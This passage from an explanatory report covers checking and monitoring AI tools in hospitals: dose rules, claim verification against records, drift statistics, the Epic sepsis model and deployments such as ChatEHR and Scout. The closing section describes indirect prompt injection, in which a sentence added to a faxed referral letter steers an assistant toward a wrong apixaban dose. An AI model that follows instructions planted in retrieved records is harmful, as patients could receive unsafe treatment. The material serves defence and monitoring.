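One stale value does no harm here because the other two conditions still hold. With two stale values, the program confirms the wrong dose to the doctor. A hospital that tested its check by making only one value stale at a time would miss this failure.

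When a value is missing, the program can still work out which doses are possible. If two conditions definitely hold, the reduced dose applies whatever the third value is. If at most one condition could hold, counting any that are unknown, the dose is 5 mg. Otherwise, the dose can't be determined until someone measures the missing value. In the last row of the table, age and weight are enough to rule out 5 mg. The program still shouldn't offer 2.5 mg, because the intended-use statement requires a recent creatinine result before the assistant gives any dose.

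A missing value must also stay missing when software copies it. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care assistant that fills blank numbers with 0.0 to keep its dashboards working. These zeros might distort an average wound size. In an apixaban dose check, a creatinine of 0.0 would suggest healthy kidneys and favour the higher dose, while a weight of 0.0 would suggest a very light patient and favour the lower one.

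Units cause similar trouble. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and Pfizer gives the threshold in an apixaban label as 1.5 mg/dL or 133 micromoles per litre. The patient's 1.9 mg/dL is about 168 on that scale. A program that expects micromoles and receives a bare "1.9" will conclude that the kidneys are fine. With the opposite mistake, a healthy 80 micromoles counts as 80 mg/dL, and every patient over 80 gets the reduced dose, which may leave them with too little protection against stroke. The program should therefore reject any value without a unit. (A faulty data feed that strips the units from a whole ward's results is easier to spot by monitoring many patients together.)

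### Calculators and rules in working prototypes

TDM-AID, a Malaysian prototype, combines a calculator with a language model for a harder dosing problem, that of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too little may not treat the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys, so pharmacists measure the drug's level in the blood and adjust the dose. In a test summarised by Apolitical, a website for public servants, two expert pharmacists scored the system's output on 30 past adult cases from one hospital against the original pharmacists' consultations.

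The calculator was right every time. Scores for the parts that relied on the LLM, GPT-4o, varied widely. Clinical judgement and core recommendations had a median score of 83%, and predictions of how the patient would respond scored 58%. Advice on when to take the next blood sample scored 0%, because the system left it out in all 30 cases. In five of the 30 cases (17%), the recommended dose exceeded a safety threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

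Those five doses are the most useful result for a hospital. The system recommended too much despite a correct calculation, because the language model still influenced the advice after the calculator had finished. A program that applied a limit to the final dose would have caught all five, so the safest place for a rule is after the model's answer, even if a calculator has already run.

Thirty cases are too few to estimate any of the rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe doses runs from about 7% to 34%. Even the calculator, which was correct in all 30 cases, could fail in up to about 10% of similar patients, and it is probably weakest on unusual cases, such as patients on dialysis. The cases were also retrospective, so they could not show whether pharmacists would have caught the high doses.

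Medi-Gemma uses the record before the model answers. A program finds the patient's number in the question, looks up the latest visit in a structured table and puts the wound measurements and nurse's notes into the prompt. An instruction in the prompt gives these values priority over anything the search retrieves. A filter also limits the search to that patient's documents, which guards against mixing up records. These steps should reduce errors from outdated notes, but they don't ensure that the model uses the values correctly. In the apixaban example, the assistant suggested 5 mg even though it had the right age, weight and creatinine.

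After the model answers, Medi-Gemma matches key terms to fixed risk levels. "Crepitus", the crackle of gas under the skin, triggers the highest level, and "pus" triggers the second highest. Another filter replaces answers that contain banned phrases. These rules are easy to inspect, but a plain keyword match would also flag "no crepitus". Filtering phrases is less reliable than checking a dose field, because a model can word the same unsafe dose in many ways.

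Quadri and colleagues say that the design eliminates drift away from the patient's current state. Their tests on de-identified records and simulated workflows show that the parts can work together. They report no accuracy figures, comparison system or error counts, so the paper doesn't show how often the answers are right.

### Matching claims to the record, with a model as judge

Fixed rules can check doses and thresholds but not a sentence such as "the patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock". To check that, software has to find the relevant passages in the notes, and then a person or a program has to decide whether they support the sentence.

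A database query can do much of the checking when the relevant facts are in structured data. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example claim "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours". The system maps the medical terms to a standard vocabulary, and an LLM writes a query that searches the patient's tables. The system also uses a knowledge graph, a store of linked medical facts, to recognise which drugs belong to the class named in the claim. The result is easy to audit because an analyst can read the query. But if the LLM writes the wrong query, the database will return a precise answer that does not address the claim.

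Checking a claim against free text in the record requires a search by meaning or wording. The search finds related passages but doesn't show whether they support the claim. For example, a search for "the patient takes apixaban" might return "patient stopped apixaban in March". A second language model can read the claim and the passages together to assess whether they agree.

VeriFact combines the search and the judge. An LLM splits the text into simple claims and the patient's notes into simple facts. For each claim, the software retrieves up to 50 related facts, with the time and type of each note. The LLM then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason. The LLM marked the breathing-tube claim as not supported because the nursing notes showed that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure.

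Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on two sets of hospital summaries for 100 patients, one written by the original doctors and the other by an LLM that had read the notes. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the researchers used the majority label, with further review where all three disagreed. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or more than two minutes per judgement, which is why automating it is appealing.

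| Text from the LLM | VeriFact's agreement with the majority view | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The preprint's conclusion that VeriFact may exceed the average clinician at this task is too generous. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so any careful reader will tend to agree with the vote more often than with another individual. A fairer test would compare VeriFact and a single clinician against the same independent panel.

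Overall agreement also doesn't show how well VeriFact catches unsupported statements, which matter most. The LLM wrote its summaries from the same notes that VeriFact searched, so most of its statements were supported and easy to label. The clinicians often disagreed about the rest. When at least one of them had marked a single claim as not supported, they agreed only 34% of the time, though selecting claims this way lowers the figure somewhat. A hospital therefore can't assume that VeriFact catches nearly 93% of false statements.

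In one example, VeriFact split a one-paragraph summary into 30 claims. At 88.8% agreement, about three of the 30 labels would be wrong, although some of those errors would only be mix-ups between "not supported" and "not addressed".

Agreement was lower for the doctors' own summaries, at about 79% even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Doctors had included facts they learned at the bedside or from notes outside the dataset, and VeriFact could not find them. The same would happen whenever a doctor adds a new fact to an AI draft.

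Changing how VeriFact's prompt presented the times and order of the facts made little difference to the results, and the researchers suspect that the judge made little use of this information. Such a judge could accept "the patient weighs 71 kg" on the basis of a three-year-old note. Ordinary code should check the dates instead, because an outdated weight could lead to a wrong dose.

The dataset's records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and are mainly intensive care notes, imaging reports and heart reports. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that accompanies the study's publication in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. This version has 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from several other model families. Both versions test whether a summary matches the notes, not whether a treatment suits the patient.

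### When to pass, flag or block

The response to a failed check should depend on how reliable the check is. If a fixed rule and fresh structured data contradict a dose, the dose is very likely wrong, and blocking the suggestion does little harm because the doctor can still write an order. A model judge that mislabels about one claim in nine should only flag claims, because letting it block them would hold up correct summaries every day.

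Blocking the doctor's own order is a more serious step, because a specialist may have a good reason to depart from the label's recommended dose. The hospital could let the doctor override the block by giving a written reason, which the pharmacist reads before releasing the drug.

Doctors who see many needless flags learn to click past them. A green tick beside the dose can also mislead, because it suggests that the whole recommendation is safe when the program has only compared three numbers with one rule. A message that states what was checked, such as "dose matches the label for age, weight and creatinine; interactions not checked", reduces the risk of automation bias.

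### What these checks miss

A check against the record is only as reliable as the record itself. If a nurse types 85 kg instead of 58 kg, checking the entry's unit and date would not catch the error. This patient's age and creatinine would still trigger the lower dose, but a patient with normal creatinine would get too much with the same error. Comparing the entry with earlier weights could reveal a jump of 27 kg in a week, but not a plausible value that belongs to another patient.

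Chung and colleagues point out that a clinician may correct a mistake in a new note while the old note stays in the file, where VeriFact can retrieve the mistake as fact. AI drafts could make this worse, because if a doctor signs a summary containing an invented diagnosis, the next check will find a note that supports it. Hospitals could label AI-drafted passages and exclude them as evidence until a clinician has confirmed them against another source.

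The apixaban formula also misses exclusions that appear only in free text, such as a mechanical valve mentioned in a surgeon's letter. An LLM could search the notes for a short list of these exclusions and show the doctor any passage it finds. This would be a sensible use of an imperfect model, because the doctor can dismiss a false alarm after a few seconds of reading. But even if the search finds nothing, the patient may still have an exclusion such as bleeding.

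Omitted advice, the main source of severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, is even harder to catch, because a program that checks claims has nothing to check when the model leaves something out. For example, TDM-AID omitted advice on blood samples. A pharmacist can list what every answer of a given type must include, such as interactions and a date for the next kidney test, and the schema can make each item a required field. This works for common orders, but nobody can write such a list for every question a doctor might ask.

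Many clinical questions also have no rule for a program to apply. An anticoagulant's label gives the dose for an 82-year-old woman with poor kidney function, but no formula settles whether she should take the drug at all if she falls every month. A program can confirm her age and that the notes mention falls. The decision still requires a doctor's judgement and the patient's own view, so the screen should mark the recommendation as unchecked.

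Finally, a judge can share the errors of the model it checks. In the VeriFact preprint, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. If it misunderstood an abbreviation while writing, it could easily misunderstand it again while judging. A judge from another model family may avoid that mistake, but it will still go wrong if both models read the same outdated note or hidden instruction. The apixaban formula avoids this second problem only because it takes no free text as input.

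## How can a hospital tell that inputs or outputs have become abnormal?

Hospitals need to check both individual values and patterns across many values, because each check misses errors that the other catches. Suppose a laboratory's software update switches creatinine from mg/dL to µmol/L, but the hospital's sepsis model still expects mg/dL. A patient's result of 1.9 mg/dL then reaches the model as 168. A check on that single value can reject it, because nobody has a creatinine of 168 mg/dL. A check on the whole day's results can find the cause, because every creatinine value from that laboratory has risen about 88-fold at once.

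### Checks on one case

Before the model runs, an input check looks for missing values, values outside fixed limits, and patients unlike those in the training data.

The limits have to be wide enough to accept extreme but real values. Patients with failed kidneys can have a creatinine above 15 mg/dL, so a hospital might accept anything from 0.1 to 40, which still excludes a result of 168 sent in µmol/L. Wrong units are harder to catch in a weight. A 58 kg patient weighs 128 pounds, and if that is recorded as 128 kg, it falls within the limits because many patients do weigh that much.

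How the software handles a rejected value matters as much as the limits. Many predictive scores need a number in every field, so their software fills a blank with a typical value, such as the hospital's median creatinine. If it does this after rejecting the creatinine of 168, it scores a patient with failing kidneys as if their creatinine were healthy, which probably lowers the sepsis score. It is safer to withhold the score, or at least to show it with a warning that creatinine is missing.

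A patient can differ from those in the training data even when each value is ordinary on its own. A height of 190 cm is ordinary and so is a weight of 45 kg, but few adults have both. Software can measure how far a patient's values are from the training average, taking into account which values usually rise and fall together, and flag any patient beyond a set distance. The hospital needs the training data or a statistical summary of it, which the vendor may not provide. A flagged patient's prediction may still be correct, but there is less reason to trust it.

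Another approach needs no training data from the vendor. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an "ensemble monitoring model" for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Several other models examine the same scan, and their level of agreement with the main model indicates how far to trust its finding. The radiologist gets this signal with the scan, long before anyone could calculate an error rate. The models may still agree on a wrong finding if they were trained on similar scans.

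### Comparing current patients with past ones

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a set of values has moved from a reference set. An analyst sorts last year's creatinine results into bins and records the share in each, then does the same for this month. For each bin, the analyst subtracts the reference share *r* from the current share *c* and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of their ratio. The index is the sum over all bins:

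PSI = Σ (*c* − *r*) × ln(*c* / *r*)

| Creatinine, mg/dL | Reference share | Current share | *c* − *r* | ln(*c* / *r*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.0 | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| 1.0 to under 1.5 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| 1.5 or more | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |

The total is about 0.10. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative, and a fall in one bin can't cancel a rise in another.

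Analysts usually treat a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 as a small change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as large. These cut-offs are conventions made popular by credit scoring and are not based on harm to patients. They also don't adjust for the number of patients. With ten bins, a large reference set and 100 current patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. With 10,000 current patients, that average falls to about 0.001, so even a PSI of 0.03 would be a real change, though perhaps an unimportant one.

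The index doesn't identify the cause of a change either. The change in the table could be due to a new kidney unit or to a new analyser that reads high. Suppose instead that the patients haven't changed, but one of five equally busy laboratories has started reporting creatinine in micromoles. All its results fall in the top bin, and the shares become 40%, 24% and 36%. The PSI is 0.13, hardly more than for the change in the table, although a fifth of the creatinine values are now in the wrong unit.

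The PSI is even less likely to reveal the fault if the single-case check removes the impossible values before anyone calculates it. The values from the remaining four laboratories look the same as last year's, so the PSI is close to zero. The fault would appear only in the share of missing values, which would rise from, say, 4% to about 23%. A hospital should therefore chart rejected and missing values separately for each laboratory or ward. Charting average recorded weight by ward would also expose a ward that had begun entering weights in pounds instead of kilograms, because its average would more than double.

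A stable PSI also does not mean that the model is still accurate. If doctors start giving a new drug that lowers fever, temperature may predict sepsis less well even though most other inputs look the same as before. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a change in the data and a loss of performance are separate statistical questions that need separate tests. A hospital can run the data test every night because it doesn't require outcomes, but only the performance test can show whether the change has made the predictions worse.

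### A control chart for overrides

A hospital can also measure clinicians' reactions quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of governance, recommends choosing the indicators in advance, including override rates (how often clinicians reject or change the software's advice), alert volume and patterns of missing data.

A control chart separates ordinary weekly variation from a change that deserves an investigation. Suppose doctors usually override 30% of the assistant's suggestions and the hospital sees 200 cases a week. The standard error of the weekly rate is

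√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.032.

Three standard errors ("three sigma") come to about 9.7 percentage points, so the upper limit is 39.7% and the lower limit is 20.3%. A week with 80 overrides has a rate of 40% and triggers a signal on the chart, while 79 overrides would fall just inside the limit.

The lower limit on the override rate matters too. If overrides fall to 15%, the assistant may have improved, or doctors may have stopped reading its answers. The hospital can review a sample of accepted suggestions to find out which. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because doctors may be rejecting good advice that interrupts them at a bad moment.

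With no real change, a chart like this gives a false alarm about one week in 370. A hospital with 100 such charts would get about one a month, which is manageable. Slow detection of small changes is a bigger problem. If the true override rate rises to 35%, each week has only about an 8% chance of crossing the limit, and the average wait is around three months. Grouping the data into four-week points of 800 cases lowers the upper limit to 34.9%, so the chart has a slightly better than even chance of signalling at the first point. But a sudden failure could then go unnoticed for most of a month, so it makes sense to run both weekly and four-week charts.

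All this assumes that the cases are independent. If one consultant rejects every suggestion, the weekly rate will depend heavily on that consultant's holidays.

### What to watch in an LLM

An LLM assistant reads and writes free text and has few numerical inputs to sort into bins, so a hospital has to choose features of the text that a program can count.

| Signal | What a change could mean | What it misses |
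|---|---|---|
| Refusals and "unable to answer" | A data feed has failed, or a new model version is more cautious | Cases where the model guesses when it should decline |
| Length of answers | A new model version, or retrieval that returns fewer passages | A wrong dose in an answer of normal length |
| Unsupported claims in a sample | The model is inventing more, or retrieval is finding less of the record | Omitted findings |
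| Query patterns | Staff have found a new use, or someone is misusing an account | Misuse that resembles normal work |
| Answers to a fixed set of questions | Someone has changed the model, the prompt or the retrieval | Failures on kinds of question outside the set |

Query patterns can show that people are using a tool for purposes outside its intended-use statement. If a tenth of the questions to the apixaban assistant concern children's antibiotics, its test results no longer reflect how people use it. An account that opens hundreds of charts overnight is a security matter. Most unexpected changes, though, have more ordinary causes. At Duke University's hospitals, weekly use of an assistant named Scout jumped by 54.9% in June 2026, while the number of active users grew by 8.8%. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health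 Record Search*, trace the growth mainly to existing users. A monitor that tracked only total use would have raised an alarm without showing how many people had caused the increase.

The fixed question set is the best defence against unannounced changes. A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing anything on the doctor's screen, and the new version may be worse at some tasks. Arnett reports ECRI's advice to keep reviewing outputs, especially after updates. To do this, the hospital writes, say, 200 questions with invented charts and approved answers, and a program submits all of them every week. One question would cover the 82-year-old who needs 2.5 mg of apixaban. Another might cover a patient aged exactly 80 who weighs exactly 60 kg, because both models and programmers make mistakes at cutoff values.

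Suppose the assistant gets 190 answers right one week and 178 the next. Since the questions are the same, the analyst can count the ones whose result changed. If 16 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 1% of the time with no real change. The hospital should also run each question several times at the start, because an LLM can answer the same question differently from one run to the next and the analyst needs to know how often that happens.

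In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed set of test questions becomes outdated, because the questions can end up in a model's training data and doctors change how they write notes and use the tool. The researchers built a program that writes new questions from recent de-identified records. Clinicians checked its first 675 questions and judged 83.7% clinically relevant, and the researchers kept 508. The program then wrote a new set from admissions two years later without further work by clinicians, and these questions were about as hard as the old ones.

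A hospital can compare the model's scores on old and new questions to help identify what has changed. If scores on the old questions fall while the charts used to answer them stay the same, something in the system has changed. If scores on the old questions hold steady but scores on new ones fall, the records or the questions have probably become harder for the model.

Cahoon and colleagues also found that, in a sample of 50 questions across the models they tested, 99.2% of the facts in the answers were faithful to the record. Yet even the best of the nine models, in its best configuration, left out roughly a quarter of the facts in the reference answers. A monitor that only counts invented facts would miss these omissions, but comparing answers with the reference answers in a test set can reveal them.

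### ChatEHR at Stanford

ChatEHR is an LLM assistant that Stanford Medicine built into its EHR. It puts a patient's record, including years of notes, in the model's prompt so that staff can ask questions about it. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on 9 September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

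*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity covers whether the software runs, including response times, errors and time-outs. Performance covers whether the output is right, and impact covers whether it helps clinicians and patients.

To measure performance, Stanford took a 10% sample of conversations and selected the summary requests, the most common medical task. Software adapted from VeriFact compared each summary with the patient's record. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the record did not contain it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it. Kim and colleagues define "hallucination" much more broadly. The researchers had run the same analysis on one month of the pilot.

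| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

The launch figures add up to 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. That is a lot for a document doctors read to save time, although not every such claim would matter to the patient. In the pilot, manual reviewers found mostly confused numbers and mistakes about the order of events, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. A doctor would notice an invented disease more easily than a potassium result attached to the wrong day.

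The absolute figure is uncertain because another LLM did the judging. In VeriFact's original test, between 7% and 11% of its labels for LLM-written text disagreed with the clinicians' majority view. At those rates, a summary of 30 claims would have two or three disputed labels, which is close to the 2.33 unsupported claims that ChatEHR's monitor counted. Stanford's version uses a different model and judges passages of 500 characters, so its error rate may be higher or lower. The count is more useful as a trend, because a judge that is too strict by the same amount each month would still show a sudden rise. This works only while the judge stays the same, because a hospital that upgrades the assistant and the judge on the same day can't tell which upgrade changed the count.

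Users can also rate an answer with a thumb up or down. About 5% of them do, and two-thirds of the ratings are positive. The share of positive ratings ranged from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for lists of barriers to discharge. This difference is weak evidence that the lists are more accurate, because users can only mark down errors they notice. A doctor who asks for a summary because they have no time to read the chart would struggle to notice a missing diagnosis.

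Fixed tasks are easier to monitor. Stanford has seven "automations", each of which runs the same prompt on many patients, for example to find those who might be suitable for hospice care. For a new automation, clinicians label a set of test cases, and staff rerun the set whenever the LLM changes. At intervals, they also extract some of the test patients' records again and compare them with the saved versions. This design is sensible because it separates model failures from data-feed failures. If the model still gives the right answer from the saved record but not from the fresh copy, the fault is in the data feed.

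In daily use, clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they reviewed. Because they reviewed only patients the system had flagged, this figure doesn't show how many suitable patients the system missed.

Shah and colleagues expect that users may verify answers less often as they get used to the tool, which is another change that output checks won't detect. They suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. If the share of answers that users check falls from 40% to 5% over a year, the hospital has lost much of its human review, even if the model performs exactly as before.

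### Errors that looked normal at Duke

Scout, the Duke assistant, cites a source for each claim and does not recommend treatment. Yeh and colleagues analysed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months and describe two defects found in the process.

In April 2026, clinicians testing a task that drafted discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread a dose written out in words and added up its parts incorrectly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such instructions could see the mistake. Refusal counts and answer lengths would have been normal. Duke changed the task to copy medication details word for word and do no dose arithmetic, then extended the rule to every Scout user. No faulty output had entered a patient's chart.

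The other defect was in retrieval. A component that fetches evidence could fail partway through, and Scout might in principle then answer without supporting evidence. Duke moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two regression tests, which now run before every release. These tests confirm that an old fault has not returned, but they won't find new ones.

Scout logs every use of a saved prompt, with the response, its citations and any feedback. If a fault emerges later, Duke can find the users who may have seen it. The depth of review depends on how widely staff share a prompt. Of 752 saved prompts in use, two had completed approval for the whole health system, the stage that requires continuing automated fact-checks and audits by another LLM. Most of the rest depend on the user or a small team to check the output. Yeh and colleagues had no complete record of incidents,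 so their logs are much better evidence of how people used Scout than of how often it was wrong.

### Why accuracy is harder to monitor

A hospital can spot a missing creatinine value immediately, but it may not be able to spot a wrong prediction until the patient's outcome is known. Analysts need days of follow-up and chart review to check a sepsis score that predicts the next few hours, and at least 30 days to check a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review of how medical AI degrades, notes that for some tasks the true answer is impossible to get.

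For LLM answers, the usual substitute is expert review, but experts can read only a few answers. Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers are dangerously wrong and pharmacists review 50 a week. Over 12 weeks, they would expect to find six dangerous answers among 600, or 12 if the true rate doubled to 2%. A three-sigma chart would not signal until they had found 14, so it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the doubling within those three months. Reviewing more answers about anticoagulants, insulin and other high-risk drugs, and fewer about discharge paperwork, would make better use of the same hours.

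Overall accuracy can also hide a drop in accuracy for a smaller group. If a model is 90% accurate for everyone and then falls to 70% for the 10% of patients who don't speak English, overall accuracy drops only to 88%. The hospital has to calculate accuracy for each group separately, and because each group has fewer cases, a drop takes longer to detect.

Treatment can make a correct alert look false, as in a silent trial, and the problem grows once doctors act on the alerts. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors prevent 20 of those cases by treating them quickly. Analysts then count 20 correct alerts and 80 false alarms, so only 20% of the alerts appear correct when 40% were. The model looks less accurate as doctors prevent more cases. If the developer retrains it on these records, the new version may learn to classify similar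 patients as safe.

Alerts can also have the opposite effect and make a model look more accurate than it is. Common definitions of sepsis require a suspected infection, and researchers often infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. An alert prompts doctors to place those orders, so some patients will meet the definition partly because the model flagged them.

A hospital could avoid both biases by withholding a random share of alerts, but few ethics committees would accept that for sepsis. The hospital could instead compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are similar except for the alert, so the comparison estimates the alert's effect near the threshold, but it gives little information about the sickest patients.

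Some monitoring systems use substitutes for accuracy. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a platform for radiology AI, tested in simulated conditions at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. The platform tracked the inputs, the AI's outputs and how often radiologists agreed with them. Each hospital kept its patient data and shared only the monitoring results. Falling agreement may be an early sign of drift. Rising agreement is harder to interpret. The study uses it as a sign of increasing automation bias, but it may also mean the model has improved. Hospitals can use these signals to decide when experts should review a sample of scans.

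### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of EHR software, is the best-known case of a model that hospitals installed widely but tested late. Its first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

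The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of this version. Part of such a spread can come from the method, since some analysts use each patient's highest score from the whole stay and others evaluate every score separately. A hospital that wants to track accuracy over time has to use the same method throughout.

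The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

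A chart of alerts per 100 inpatients would have shown the change within days, without outcome data, but not how many of the extra alerts were false. Some were correct because the inpatient population was sicker. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, and those with severe COVID-19 were at risk of organ failure. Nurses had to answer twice as many alerts per patient, whether or not the alerts were correct.

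Epic has since replaced the model that produced these results. Version 2, released in November 2022, is a different type of model that learns from each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is much higher than Michigan's 0.63, though the patients and methods differ.

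The study still found many false alarms and large differences between institutions. A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms because most patients don't have sepsis. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, a threshold that catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 15% of the other patients would produce 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones, so roughly four in five alerts would be wrong. Local training also complicates monitoring because each hospital now runs its own version of the model, so good results elsewhere are weaker evidence that the local version works.

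### What the guidance asks, and what hospitals do

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 they published joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The voluntary guidance recommends that hospitals test AI tools locally, monitor them after launch in proportion to the risk, and report AI-related safety events confidentially. It sets no numerical limit for drift or error rates. According to Joyce and colleagues, it counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events. This definition is useful for monitoring because a hospital that follows it would record a wrong apixaban dose even if the pharmacist caught it in time.

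Joyce and colleagues found that some health systems send every safety report that might involve AI to someone with AI expertise. This helps only when the person filing the report knows that AI played a part. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI. It proposes that developers track drift and stability while hospitals monitor the tool's safety in practice.

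European law puts more of the duty to monitor on the maker. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that this monitoring cover input drift, output patterns and clinicians' overrides. The maker can see few of these without the hospital's data, so the paper recommends that the purchase contract specify which monitoring each party does.

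Practice lags behind the guidance. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals that Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* (2025), 61% of those using predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. The survey doesn't show how often they did so. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier they had monitored nothing, and that their first improvement was to check each model once a year, an interval long enough to miss the whole first wave of COVID-19.

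Hospitals get limited help from their suppliers. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. Developers with a plan may not follow it, and some may monitor without publishing one, but the figure is low enough that a hospital should ask about monitoring before it buys a tool.

Cost is a large part of the explanation. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit, says that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. It describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. A small hospital may have no data scientist, but it could still count missing inputs, alerts per 100 patients and overrides, and rerun a fixed set of questions each week, because none of this requires outcome data or much statistics.

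Someone also has to respond when a measure changes. Vanderbilt University (2025) designed its monitoring dashboard, VAMOS, with summaries and a page for each model so that teams across the health system could use it. Keyes and colleagues want every monitoring plan to state when people will review each measure, who must act if it changes and what they must do. For the override chart, the plan might require a pharmacist to read 20 of the rejected suggestions within two working days of a signal, and it should name the person who can switch the assistant off if those suggestions prove dangerous.

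## How are models tested for and protected from hidden instructions?

A hospital's assistant reads whatever the search returns from the chart, and some of that text comes from outside the hospital. In the apixaban example, it comes from a faxed referral letter, which software converts to text and files in the 82-year-old's chart next to her own doctors' notes. When the doctor asks for a dose, the search may pick out the letter because it mentions apixaban. If someone has added a sentence to the letter that favours the full 5 mg dose, the model receives that sentence along with the correct age, weight and creatinine.

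### Why a model can mistake a letter for an instruction

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. A well-written database stores a letter as a string of characters, and nothing in the letter can make it delete a record. An LLM has no such barrier, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers insert markers to show where the operator's instructions end and other text begins, and they train the model to prioritize the instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns to prioritize the instructions from examples, so it can fail to do so on text unlike those examples.

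A prompt injection is direct when the person using the assistant types the injected instructions, and indirect when the instructions are in a document, usually without the user's knowledge. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* separates both from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the model's safety limits, for example through role-play. Login rights and logs give some protection against direct injection because the attacker needs access to the assistant. An indirect attacker only needs to get a document into the chart, and hospitals accept letters from unknown senders every day.

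Hidden instructions are harder to guard against in medical records because genuine letters are full of instructions, such as "stop ibuprofen" or "continue apixaban", that the assistant should take into account. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) also counts persuasive text as prompt injection, such as a note claiming that a team of specialists agreed on the wrong treatment. This is broader than the usual definition, but such text may lead to the same wrong dose. It doesn't need to be hidden, because a false sentence in ordinary type would look like part of the letter. It would also remain legible after faxing, whereas white type would be lost.

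### What the attack studies tested

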